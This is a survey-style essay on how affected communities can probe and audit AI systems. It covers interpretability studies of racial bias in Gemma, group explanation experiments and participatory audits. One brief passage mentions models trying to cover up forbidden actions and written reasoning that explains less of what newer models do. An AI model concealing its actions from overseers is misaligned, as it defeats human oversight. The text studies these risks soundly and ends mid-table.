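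In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study how two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 represented race in hospital discharge notes for Black and white patients. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. In the smaller model, it also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration, links that the method can find without anyone suspecting them beforehand. The larger model made similar associations.

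Ahsan and Wallace next turned this feature up while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. This raised the share of patients classified as at risk by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The feature could therefore cause worse judgements about Black patients. None of the models' written reasoning included race as a factor, so a doctor could not have learned the cause by reading it.

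The results on more realistic tasks were much weaker. Ahsan and Wallace inserted the patient's race into otherwise identical cases and asked, for example, whether the patient was at risk of a given condition or should get pain medication. In all five tests, the models leaned slightly but significantly more towards "yes" for one race than for the other. In one test, the difference favoured Black patients who needed pain relief. Switching off every race-related feature they had found left the difference unchanged in three tests and reduced it slightly in two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced it in four.

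Here the answers differed and the models had features for race, but those features did not account for most of the difference. Race may be spread across features that also carry medical meaning, which would make it hard to remove race without removing medical information too. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 3 and found no race-related features, even though pushing the model's activations had a strong effect. When such a search finds nothing, a community should not accept that as proof that the model ignores who its members are.

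Interpreting a feature also takes some knowledge of the texts. One feature had a public label that referred to vehicle maintenance but responded to heart-valve replacements in the hospital notes, so Ahsan and Wallace had another language model write new labels from clinical text. People from a community could write labels from texts about themselves, and might recognise an everyday expression where a programmer would see a reference to crime. Comparing about 16,000 features risks chance findings, as comparing 10,000 subgroups does in FACTS. A new set of matched prompts would be a good check on a suspicious pattern.

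### Putting internal activity into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the features with ordinary sentences. They train two copies of the model under study, one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions can reveal user characteristics, such as gender or occupation, that the context implies but does not state.

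An analyst could apply this to the residents' 200 pairs and count how often the descriptions refer to an uneducated user. If they did so far more often for the dialect versions, she would have only a lead, but one much easier to present at a public meeting than a list of weights. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activations, whether or not they are true, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes an example that cites words about a white jacket that are not in the original text. Anyone can find that sort of mistake by checking the conversation, but a false statement about what the model has inferred is much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for support from other methods.

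Counting themes across both versions would cancel out mistakes unrelated to dialect, but it would not remove a bias in the tool. The copy that writes the descriptions began as the same model, so it may have learned the same stereotypes, and might call a dialect speaker uneducated even if the activations contained little information about schooling. The analyst would still have to change the activations and see whether the answers about appeals changed too.

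Developers are putting more effort into tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain whole networks to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic had already used its describing tool in pre-deployment safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, which Nanda, Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

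Anthropic itself tries to confirm the tool's output before fully trusting it, so a community should not base its case on the tool alone. The tools also may not improve in the ways a community needs. Lindsey is mostly concerned with misaligned behaviour, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and not with whether a chatbot gives some people worse advice. However, one reason for the change does affect ordinary users. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the reasoning they do write will probably explain less of what they do.

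### What access would a community need?

None of these studies gave its tools to an affected community. The dashboard study came closest, but its 19 participants used the dashboard individually, and 16 of them were students or researchers. Communities do evaluate chatbots by judging their answers, in efforts such as MonitrLLM, but looking inside the model requires much more access.

| Task | What the residents would need |
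|---|---|
| Send matched prompts | Permission to send hundreds of messages to the office's own chatbot, and dialect speakers to write them |
| Read or change the estimate of the user | Access to the model's activations, a probe, and labelled conversations to train it on |
| Search for unexpected patterns | Access to the activations, a sparse autoencoder made for that model, and many texts from each group |
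| Put the activity into words | Access to the activations, a describing tool trained for that model, and money for computing |

For open models, much of this is already available. Anthropic has released the code for its tool and trained versions for several of them, with a public demonstration on the website Neuronpedia. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also offer a demonstration there of a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. With a researcher's help, the residents could start now, but their findings would apply to the welfare office only if it used the same model. If the office paid for access to a closed model, the residents would need the provider to supply the activations or let an independent auditor run the tests and publish the results.

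The office would also have to hand over the standing instructions it gives the chatbot. Adding one sentence changed the results in Ahsan and Wallace's tests, so an audit of the same model without the office's instructions could find a bias that doesn't affect claimants or miss one that does.

Comparing real conversations as well requires knowing which users belong to the group. An auditor could use a probe to infer this, but residents who object to a chatbot working out who they are may also object to an auditor doing it. Volunteers could instead say which dialect they speak and hand over their own conversations. The auditor would then have fewer conversations, and probably few from the people who trust the office least.

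## Do explanations help groups of lay people judge a system?

Better access would give the residents of district A more to read, but they would still have to make sense of it, probably at one evening meeting and with no training in AI. Researchers have mostly tested explanations on one person at a time. Only a few have given groups of lay people an explanation, let them argue about it, and asked them whether an institution should use the system at all.

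### A trial vote on Austria's job-seeker algorithm

In *Better Together?*, Schmude and colleagues asked 43 people whether Austria should introduce the AMS algorithm, the job-seeker model described earlier, named after the country's public employment service (AMS). A private company developed the algorithm between 2015 and 2021, but AMS never used it on real job seekers and put it on hold in 2021 because of privacy objections. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about a person, such as age group, education and health, and turns the total into a probability. It counts care responsibilities only if the job seeker is a woman. Job counsellors could have overruled it only by giving a reason.

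Thirty-one people took part in eight groups of three to five, and 12 took part alone. None had technical knowledge of AI. Four groups represented people who advise job seekers, two represented job seekers, and two represented the general public. Everyone read a mock newspaper article about the algorithm and voted on it. They then worked through explanations on 36 sheets of paper, each with one question and a short answer. Nine sheets each covered the data, the details of the model, its use by counsellors, and the context, including why AMS wanted the system and who was responsible for it. People got the simplest sheets first and could ask for two more detailed levels.

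To test what people could do with the sheets, the researchers asked them four questions about Harald G., an invented 49-year-old waiter who has had knee surgery and wants to retrain. The correct answers were that he could correct his data, that the model would put him in the group with the lowest chances, that he would get closer supervision instead of training, and that he could not appeal. Fahimi and colleagues, however, describe the lowest group as getting no support. Each group of participants then had ten minutes to agree on a vote, and everyone voted again in private.

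| | 31 people in groups | 12 people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tasks correct, out of four | about 2.2 | about 3.2 |
| Reported understanding rose / stayed the same / fell | 9 / 14 / 8 | 3 / 6 / 3 |
| Confidence in their vote rose / stayed the same / fell | 14 / 12 / 5 | 6 / 3 / 3 |
| Privately supported the algorithm before / after | 10 / 11 | 4 / 2 |
| Changed their private vote | 11 | 2 |

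People working alone got about one more answer right than groups did. They tended to request at least as many sheets as a whole group, and regularly read an entire category at once. They often calculated Harald's exact score, which no group did. One group of counsellors could not tell which weights to use, and wrongly guessed from another invented job seeker's score that Harald's chance was above 25%.

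Groups were better than people working alone at turning information into arguments. In one group, three of the four members began in favour of the algorithm. Then one of them studied the weights and objected that the model favoured men and counted care duties only for women, and all four eventually voted against it. Another group compared two invented job seekers. Martin, a cleaner with only compulsory schooling, had a 52% chance of finding work, while Schifteh, a graduate looking for a job in IT, had 30%. One member pointed out the difference, and the others began to discuss what could justify it. People who had worked alone often said they missed this kind of exchange.

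Thirteen of the 43 people changed their vote, but they moved in both directions, so support for the algorithm fell only from 14 people to 13. Seven of the eight groups voted jointly to reject it. In one of those seven, a group of job seekers, three of the five members supported the algorithm in private both before and after the discussion. An office that recorded only the joint vote would wrongly conclude that most of them opposed it.

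The figures for understanding look discouraging but are hard to interpret. Several people gave themselves the same score twice, yet said they had learned a lot in between. *Better Together?* suggests that people rate their understanding against the amount of information they know exists. Someone who has read one newspaper article may think she understands the algorithm well, then find out that there are 36 sheets. Asking people both how much information they think they have and how well they understand it would help separate the two.

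### What a study of 43 people can support

The sheets worked worst for job seekers, the people whom the algorithm would have scored. Their two groups averaged about 1.5 correct answers out of four. One member said, "I'm too stupid for that", and another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context. The most successful group was five staff from job-training services who knew and trusted one another, and all five got every answer right. The researchers attributed much of the difference to trust, since strangers may be afraid to look foolish. But the five also knew the employment system from their work, so the comparison cannot show whether trust or knowledge mattered more.

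The study also does not show that people generally understand a system better alone. Eleven of the 12 individuals had been to university, compared with about half of the people in groups. The individuals had 20 minutes for the tasks and the groups had 15, because the groups needed time for their joint vote. Group members also shared their answers, so their 31 scores are closer to eight independent results than to 31. Without the best group, the average for groups would fall from 2.2 to about 1.8. No group discussed the algorithm without the sheets, so it is unclear how much the sheets added to the discussion.

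The researchers use the numbers only to describe their participants, not to generalise from them. The study still shows that people without technical training can find serious objections to a real system in under an hour. It also gives good reason to combine the two settings, for instance by letting people read alone before they meet.

### What people ask when they can choose

An earlier study, *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), took the opposite approach and let people ask the questions. Half of the 24 participants considered the AMS algorithm, and the other half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people's movements. Each person had 15 minutes to ask a researcher anything, then another 15 minutes with a list of questions from AI practitioners. The researcher answered aloud, and at the end the participant voted on whether to adopt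 the system.

| Category | Questions asked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 69 | What does the institution hope to achieve? |
| Usage | 89 | How would it affect the talk between counsellor and job seeker? |
| Data | 43 | Where did the training data come from? |
| System details | 187 | Which facts about a person does it consider? |

These totals exaggerate people's interest in technical matters, because most of the questions about data, and many of those about system details, came up only after participants had seen the list. The list was useful because it drew attention to subjects that people said they would not have considered, but whoever writes such a list partly determines what participants ask about.

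The questions people asked also depended on the system. Of the 31 questions about which facts a system considers, 28 were about the AMS algorithm. Of the 31 about practical operation, 30 were about the wristband, such as whether it could be worn in the shower. People who thought a system risky tended to ask why the institution wanted it, and Pamuk's system-level justification would include that reason. Only four questions were about who was responsible for introducing the system.

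Answers did not bring people closer to agreement on the AMS algorithm. One counsellor came to think the algorithm could save the state money for other purposes. Another learned that the model used the regional labour market partly as a stand-in for where people lived, and called that discriminatory. Five people voted for the algorithm, six voted against it and one declined to vote, whereas 11 of the 12 who considered the wristband accepted it. An explanation can succeed without producing consensus, since it may help people see exactly what they disagree about.

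Some participants preferred to rely on another person's judgement. One job seeker asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Schmude and colleagues call this outsourcing. It is a sensible way to share the work of understanding a complicated subject, but it makes people dependent on whoever they ask.

### Explanations that a community makes for itself

Kou and Gui studied *League of Legends* players who asked one another their questions on a forum owned by Riot Games. The company also ran the game and its automated moderation, which could impose penalties ranging from blocking a player's chat to permanently suspending an account. Researchers in explainable AI usually try to explain how a system reached its decision, but the players also wanted to know what behavior the community accepts and what to do next.

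Kou and Gui conclude that explanation is something a community does together, as well as information a developer provides. When players explained penalties to newcomers, they taught them the community's standards, which no feature attribution contains. This also reinforces the existing rules, because people who learn why the community punishes an insult are learning to accept them. The Austrian participants had facts about the model but no decisions from it, while the players had plenty of decisions but few reliable facts. Benefit claimants would need both facts and decisions to judge the fraud model.

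### Do groups use AI more wisely?

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment comparing groups with individuals, although it tested AI advice instead of explanations. The researchers recruited 326 people online to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and randomly assigned them to decide alone or to agree on an answer in a chatroom. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, the court program described earlier.

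Groups were not significantly more accurate than individuals and did not understand the AI significantly better. They followed its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. In the chat logs, some members took the prediction as the starting point for their own opinion, and some groups used it to break a tie, which may explain why they followed it more. However, groups were more confident when they correctly overruled the AI, and their decisions were fairer by a measure that compares accuracy between groups of defendants. Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied on the AI less, but their decisions were no more accurate or fair.

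Explanations do not reliably help lay people judge a system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even when those decisions were wrong. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) found that different explanations of a model that predicts reoffending helped people assess its accuracy, its fairness or the reliability of its probabilities, but none improved people's own predictions on all three counts together. More encouragingly, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations specifically about fairness made non-experts' parole decisions fairer.

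All these people were deciding individual cases with help from a system. Residents who judge the system itself have a different task, and good explanations might help them more. But they could make a similar mistake if they let an official's claim that the model is "90% accurate" settle an argument about whom it harms.

### The risk of groupthink

The one Austrian group that voted for the AMS algorithm came close to groupthink, in which members value agreement so highly that they stop examining the alternatives. Three of its four members had initially opposed the algorithm. One said that AI would come "whether we like it or not", another agreed to say yes for the sake of an overall solution, and the third said yes while "leaning towards 'no'". The members were all retired and pointed out that the algorithm would not affect them. They had also read mostly about the data, so they paid little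 attention to the weights that turned another group against the algorithm. All four still voted yes in the private vote afterwards.

Groups can ask someone to argue the opposing case. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to a language model, partly because people who only pretend to disagree may be unconvincing and may feel excluded. The groups again predicted reoffending with advice from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made this AI worse for Black defendants with few earlier crimes by leaving them out of its training data. Its accuracy was 48% for these defendants, compared with 66% overall.

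The most useful devil's advocate challenged the AI's advice and replied to what people said. It helped groups follow good advice and reject bad advice, but mainly for defendants like those in the training data, and not for those whom the AI treated worst. Arguing against the majority of the group had no significant effect. The experiment used GPT-3.5, so a current model might argue more persuasively. People who worked with the most useful version performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. An organiser who asks residents whether they enjoyed a meeting could therefore drop the most helpful part.

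In *XAI for Group-AI Interaction*, Naiseh, Webb and colleagues warn of another problem, equality bias, in which a group gives everyone's opinion the same weight even though some members know more. At a meeting in district A, a former benefits adviser might keep quiet about an error that nobody else would notice. The chair could ask at the start who has experience of the system and invite those people to speak before the group votes.

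### What to put in an explanation for a meeting

Lay groups need to know why an institution wants a system as well as how the model works. In the Austrian study, context was the only category of information that every group and every individual asked for. People especially valued learning about the politics behind the system and about job seekers' inability to contest its decisions. But they based their strongest objections on the weights and the worked cases. Leaving out the technical details to make the explanation friendlier would have removed the evidence for those objections.

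*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that non-experts also want explanations for particular subgroups and want to know whether an explanation is correct. The comparison between Martin and Schifteh quickly exposed a possible injustice, but because both are invented, it cannot show how many real people would lose support. To learn that, people at a meeting need counts like those for districts A and B.

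Layers of detail let people choose how much to read, but they can hide what matters most. The simplest Austrian sheets showed the weights as plus and minus signs, and the actual numbers were one level down. The counsellors who misjudged Harald's chance were confused because the two versions did not seem to match. Some participants said the information most important to them was on the most detailed level. The sheets should therefore order information by its importance to the decision rather than by its difficulty. Showing everything at once would not work either, since longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied in an experiment with 100 participants.

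Nobody has shown whether paper or speech works better for groups. Paper let the Austrian participants divide up the reading, pass sheets around and point to a number, although one complained that reading only a part was not enough. In the earlier study, several people valued being able to talk to someone, and a speaker can rephrase an answer that a listener has not understood. *Better Together?* cites an experiment by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert in which lay users preferred visual explanations but did better with text. It would be sensible to explain the system in speech at a meeting and give people a paper copy they can check or quote in an appeal.

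### Local languages and trusted explainers

An explanation can also fail because the people who write it do not know the people who will use it. *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, draws on interviews with 255 people, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Kenyan herders used software that often classed their lean local cattle as undernourished. They suspected it was comparing the animals with heavier Western breeds, but had no way to find out. Nigerian currency dealers used a forecasting app that covered more than 40 currencies but listed their own as "other". They wanted to know who had built it, because they thought the developers' reputation might reassure their customers. Telling users who built a model and where its data came from would have answered both groups better than a list of weights.

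Effoduh proposes human explainers whom the community already trusts, and compares them to griots, the storytellers who preserve and interpret history in parts of West Africa. In Tanzania, a women's health organisation used AI software to interpret ultrasound scans. The software gave no reasons when it flagged a possible problem or when its assessment changed from one scan to the next, and some women became worried or stopped trusting it. The organisation's staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the foreign developers for training. The staff then explained the results in Swahili, used familiar anecdotes, described possible errors and told women when they needed a follow-up. Because they also knew about pregnancy, they could answer questions unrelated to the software.

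Effoduh reports, from fieldwork rather than a test, that the women understood the system better and trusted it more. Greater trust is good only if the software is trustworthy. The midwives had some protection against misplaced trust because they could use their own medical knowledge and send a woman for another examination. An adviser from the tenants' union could explain the fraud model just as clearly in the residents' own language, but would have no comparable way to check it.

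## What do communities find when they audit a system?

An adviser can check officials' claims about the fraud model only by comparing them with what the model does. Researchers call this comparison an audit. In a participatory audit, affected people help choose the questions, gather the evidence or judge the results.

An audit has five main steps. Somebody chooses a question, such as whether the model flags more innocent people in district A than in district B. They then gather cases, test whether the suspected pattern is real, report what they found, and press for a remedy. The residents could agree on a question in one evening, but they would get stuck gathering cases because the welfare office holds the records for district B.

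Whoever controls a step of an audit can limit what it finds. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had asked users to help test AI products. The interviewees hoped users would notice problems their teams had overlooked, and wanted evidence to help them argue for fairness work inside the company. But they found it hard to guide users without steering them towards the faults the team already had in mind.

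They also had trouble combining many users' reports into one finding. Suppose 100 people test a chatbot, and only five speak the dialect it handles badly. If the other 95 see nothing wrong and the company goes by the majority, the audit will miss the problem.

### How Twitter users tested a cropping algorithm

Some audits have no organiser. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people investigated harmful behaviour in systems they used every day. Typically, someone comes across a problem by accident and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. If the audit succeeds, the company then makes a change.

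The best-known case began in September 2020, when a PhD student named Colin Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to make a preview, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two sides of the picture and posted it again, with the same result.

Thousands of people joined the discussion, and many ran tests. One user put the politicians Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be influencing the algorithm, so the user swapped it with Obama's blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

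These were sensible tests because each changed only one thing. But a test of two politicians cannot show how the algorithm treats people in general, and users may have been more likely to post striking results. Suppose the algorithm had chosen faces at random, and 1,000 people had each tried one picture showing both a Black person and a white person. About 500 would have seen the white person in the preview, and if only they had posted their results, the algorithm would have looked badly biased. Twitter's users did post counterexamples, but they had no good way to keep track of everyone's findings. Researchers inspired by their efforts later tested the algorithm systematically and measured disparities by race and gender.

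*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's response. In October 2020 the company explained that the algorithm predicted which part of a picture would draw people's eyes, acknowledged that this could cause harm, and apologised. In May 2021 it removed the algorithm. It also released the code and held a competition to find further biases in it.

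### Publicity and proof

Users had complained about the same algorithm in January 2019, when an image preview of four AI researchers cut off the two women's heads but not the two men's. Few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect. Shen and colleagues could not establish why the two complaints had such different results, though they suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias by 2020.

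Strong evidence does not guarantee attention. Guests on the travel site Booking.com discovered that giving a hotel the lowest mark for everything still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this, but guests had no way to talk to one another on the site, and the case got little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1. By contrast, small businesses on the review site Yelp only suspected that it hid their good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. They discussed this on Yelp's own forum, and the dispute led to wide press coverage and nearly 700 lawsuits, none of which succeeded.

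Li and colleagues analysed 17,984 tweets from four audits, including the cropping case. Most participants posted only once. Tweets that spread the news or expressed outrage seemed especially important for getting a response from companies and officials, perhaps more so than tweets that offered hypotheses or data.

In one case, a well-known programmer complained in November 2019 that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar experience, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. In another, users of Portrait AI, an app that repaints photographs in the style of old portraits, began complaining in 2020 that it turned people of colour white. The developer apologised in the app's description and promised a fix, but had not delivered one by the time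 of the study.

Benefit claimants are more likely to be in the same position as the Portrait AI users. Shen and colleagues also found their cases mainly through news and social media, so their collection is probably missing audits that nobody noticed.

### How IndieLabel lets one person check thousands of comments

A single case is sometimes enough to show a problem, however often it happens, as when Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as gorillas. Other claims require many cases, and few people have time to judge thousands of them by hand. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) developed a tool called IndieLabel to reduce this work and tried it on Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers have used these scores to reject comments or send them to a moderator.

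The user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range but includes extra comments near the threshold between toxic and non-toxic. IndieLabel then predicts how she would rate a much larger set, much as a film website predicts what a customer will like. It estimates her missing ratings from patterns in the ratings that many individual people gave when they labelled Perspective API's training data. This takes about 30 seconds.

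She next picks a topic, which can be any list of words, and IndieLabel charts where Perspective API's scores differ from the ratings it predicts she would give. Suppose she looks up 100 comments containing a slur that her community has reclaimed. IndieLabel predicts she would call 15 of them toxic, but Perspective API flags 70. She can read the comments on which they differ, choose the clearest mistakes and explain them in a report to the developer. According to *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits*, a 2022 article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), an audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

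Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool and found problems that expert audits of Perspective API had already identified, as well as others that had received little attention. Perspective API missed veiled forms of hate that reinforce stigma, and it flagged too many reclaimed slurs. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable in their community.

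IndieLabel therefore shows where a program departs from one person's judgement, which isn't necessarily where the program is wrong. The chart also relies on guesses about her opinions, which may be worse if few people like her labelled the training data, so she needs to read the comments before reporting them. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance later released a public prototype of IndieLabel, which Lam, Pan and colleagues announced in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*.

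Users' reports of harm are of little use if developers cannot act on them. Deng (2025) presents WeAudit, a system designed to help with this when users audit generative AI, such as image generators. The design followed studies of what users and industry practitioners needed. WeAudit guides users in looking for and documenting harms, and turns their findings into reports for practitioners. Practitioners described how they might fit it into their existing work, but this does not show that they would fix the faults users report.

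### Harms that take local knowledge to recognise

Hawaii requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers there now use AI to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two elementary schools in March 2025. Half the teachers had already encountered biased material when using AI for work. The researchers showed them examples from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a chat with a simulated Captain Cook.

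The teachers' complaints fell into five categories.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| False information | ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Maui |
| Superficial culture | The maths puzzle used pineapples, which recall the plantations of the colonial period |
| Western viewpoint | Accounts of the islands' history left out Queen Liliuokalani's perspective |
| Too little diversity | Pictures of a Hawaiian classroom showed only Polynesian children |
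| Culture as a thing of the past | A "modern classroom" looked to teachers like one from the 1980s |

Google and OpenAI have since replaced the models that produced these examples, so the errors may be gone. The teachers' ideas for an auditing tool are of more lasting interest. An ordinary fact-checker compares a statement with one correct answer, but a traditional Hawaiian story often has several legitimate versions. One group therefore designed a tool that would show who wrote a source and who had taught the author. Other teachers wanted to see whose perspectives an answer included or left out, or to have a bright warning that pupils could use to flag bias themselves.

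Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas into a design for a shared database of reports, in which experienced members of the community would check what newcomers had flagged. They have not tested this design with teachers. The teachers disagreed about who should run such a tool. Those in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to leave it to each school. Some teachers were afraid to put their teaching materials online because hostile people might misuse them.

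Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) looked for harms that may arise before a system produces any output in *Queering the Audits*. Queer in AI ran a 90-minute conference workshop where 16 queer participants split into four groups. Each group had one scenario: a therapy chatbot for queer young people, a free chatbot paid for by personalised adverts, a system that removes sexually explicit images, or the work of people who label hateful posts for training data. They were given a worksheet for sorting harms into four types and tracing each harm to a stage of development.

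In all four scenarios, participants traced harms to how developers had defined the problem or collected the data. To train a system to remove explicit images, for example, someone first has to decide what "explicit" means. If the people labelling the images think a drag performance is explicit, the system will learn to remove drag performances. It could still score well on an accuracy test that used the same labels.

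The scenarios described types of system rather than actual products, so the participants identified risks without measuring how often they occur. Pranav and colleagues also acknowledge that the worksheet may have led the groups to similar answers. Each group had only 30 minutes for its analysis, but one still raised the important counterargument that a young person with no safe access to a supportive therapist might be better off with a flawed chatbot than with nothing.

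### Failures behind a good rating

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) tested MonitrLLM, a browser extension for collecting evidence while people work. It adds a short form to ChatGPT. Users describe the conversation, what they wanted from it and how it went, rate it from 1 to 5, and paste in a link to the transcript. Communities can change the questions and run the software on their own computers.

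In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 had usable transcripts. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, but the students' comments and ratings indicated that 45 of the conversations (23%) had failed in some way. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4, and noted that about 10% of the information was wrong. Someone who saw only the rating or only the transcript would have missed that failure.

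Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single questions. A company that counts messages as a sign of interest could mistake a struggling user for an enthusiastic one. People naturally write again when the first answer is bad, so these figures don't show that long conversations cause failure. The students also chose which conversations to report, so the 23% failure rate applies only to those conversations, not to all their use of ChatGPT. To learn whether a chatbot served its members worse than other people, a community would need reports from both groups, collected in the same way.

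### Tampering that participants overlooked

PHAWM, a British research project, develops methods and software that help people without AI expertise carry out audits. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), a study linked to the project, describes three workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine for Wikipedia. Participants first searched for "famous doctor" with a simple program that matches keywords, then with MonoT5, an AI model that also takes account of meaning. MonoT5's results were much more relevant, scoring a perfect 1 on a standard measure, compared with 0.09 for the keyword search.

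Participants noticed that most of the doctors were men and most were European, which this score could not show. They also wanted to know where the articles came from, how the program ranked them, and how to report a bad result. The researchers then gave them filters and a button that evened out the results by characteristics such as country, but one participant compared this to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

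In the last task, participants searched for the painkiller Tylenol and saw five results. One was a biography of Helen Keaney that would normally have ranked 17th. The researchers had moved it into the top five by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. Participants at first accepted the results as genuine and became suspicious only after the organisers had repeatedly asked them to look more closely. MonoT5 had impressed them in the earlier tasks, which Rezk and colleagues think made them less critical.

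### Who controlled each step

Most of these audits gave participants control over some steps but not others.

| Step | Twitter cropping | IndieLabel | Search engine | MonitrLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Users | Participants, for a system the researchers chose | Researchers | Researchers |
| Gathering cases | Users | Researchers | Researchers | Students |
| Testing | Users | Participants | Participants | Researchers, using the students' comments |
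| Reporting | Users and journalists | Participants | Researchers | Researchers |
| Remedy | Twitter | The developer | None needed, as the researchers ran the system themselves | OpenAI |

Researchers had practical reasons for keeping control. Rezk and colleagues could not have planted a false result in someone else's search engine, and they needed every participant to search for the same words. They acknowledge that those words may have had little to do with what participants normally look for. A tenants' union that copied the method would need to let its members choose the searches.

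Even the Twitter users, who ran every other step themselves, could not make the company change anything. If a company decides both what an audit examines and what to change afterward, the audit can easily become another form of token participation.

### Do communities find what experts miss?

Most of the evidence supports the claim that affected people find problems that developers overlooked. Researchers often go further and argue that affected people find problems that experts overlook. Twitter said it had tested its cropping algorithm for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues also describe a team that spent months reducing racial and gender bias in an image-captioning program, then learned after its release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Neither example shows that independent experts would have missed the problem.

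The IndieLabel study comes closest to a real comparison with experts, because experts had already audited the same program. The 17 participants confirmed some of the experts' findings and added new ones. But the experts had worked earlier and with other methods. Some of the new findings may be due to the tool rather than to who used it, since the experts didn't get the same half hour with IndieLabel.

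Pranav and colleagues did not compare their audit with a conventional one, so they say they cannot show that it found anything a conventional audit would miss. Because their participants had technical backgrounds in AI, the workshop also does not show what queer people outside the field would notice.

The search-engine study compared its participants with a relevance score, which is a weak baseline because it is not designed to detect bias. An expert who counted the women in the results would have found the same imbalance. The organisers had also begun each workshop with a search for "chemist" that showed how few women and people from ethnic minorities appeared, so participants knew to look for this. Participants missed the tampering, which nobody had prepared them to look for.

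The Hawaiian workshops provide better evidence that background matters, because participants with different knowledge of the culture looked at the same material. One AI-generated picture misrepresented the ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Teachers in one workshop could not tell that the picture was wrong because they had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the examples at once, but expected many teachers newly arrived from the mainland to use them "without thinking twice". Most of the 22 found the pineapple puzzle offensive, but some saw no bias in it. Like the newcomers, an outside expert would probably have missed the problems.

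In a fair test, the organisers would plant several known faults in a system and give experts and affected people the same amount of time to audit it. They would then count the real faults and false alarms each group reported. Rezk and colleagues have shown that planting a fault is feasible. Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to use both kinds of auditor, since lay participants recognised cultural errors that newcomers missed but failed to spot tampering that a technical check might have caught.

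### Seeing a pattern without knowing its cause

Tests from outside a system, such as sending matched prompts to a chatbot, can reveal that a group is treated badly but not why. Business owners on Yelp saw good reviews disappear after they turned down advertising. They thought Yelp was punishing them, but others on the forum suggested that the filter removed reviews from accounts that looked fake, for instance because they had no profile picture and few friends. Either could explain a missing review, and the owners could not inspect the filter to find out which was right.

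In the search for "famous doctor", the keyword program picked 100 pages and MonoT5 then ranked them. The shortage of women in the results could have arisen at either stage or in Wikipedia itself, and the remedy depends on where it arose.

| What auditors would need to see | What they could check | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
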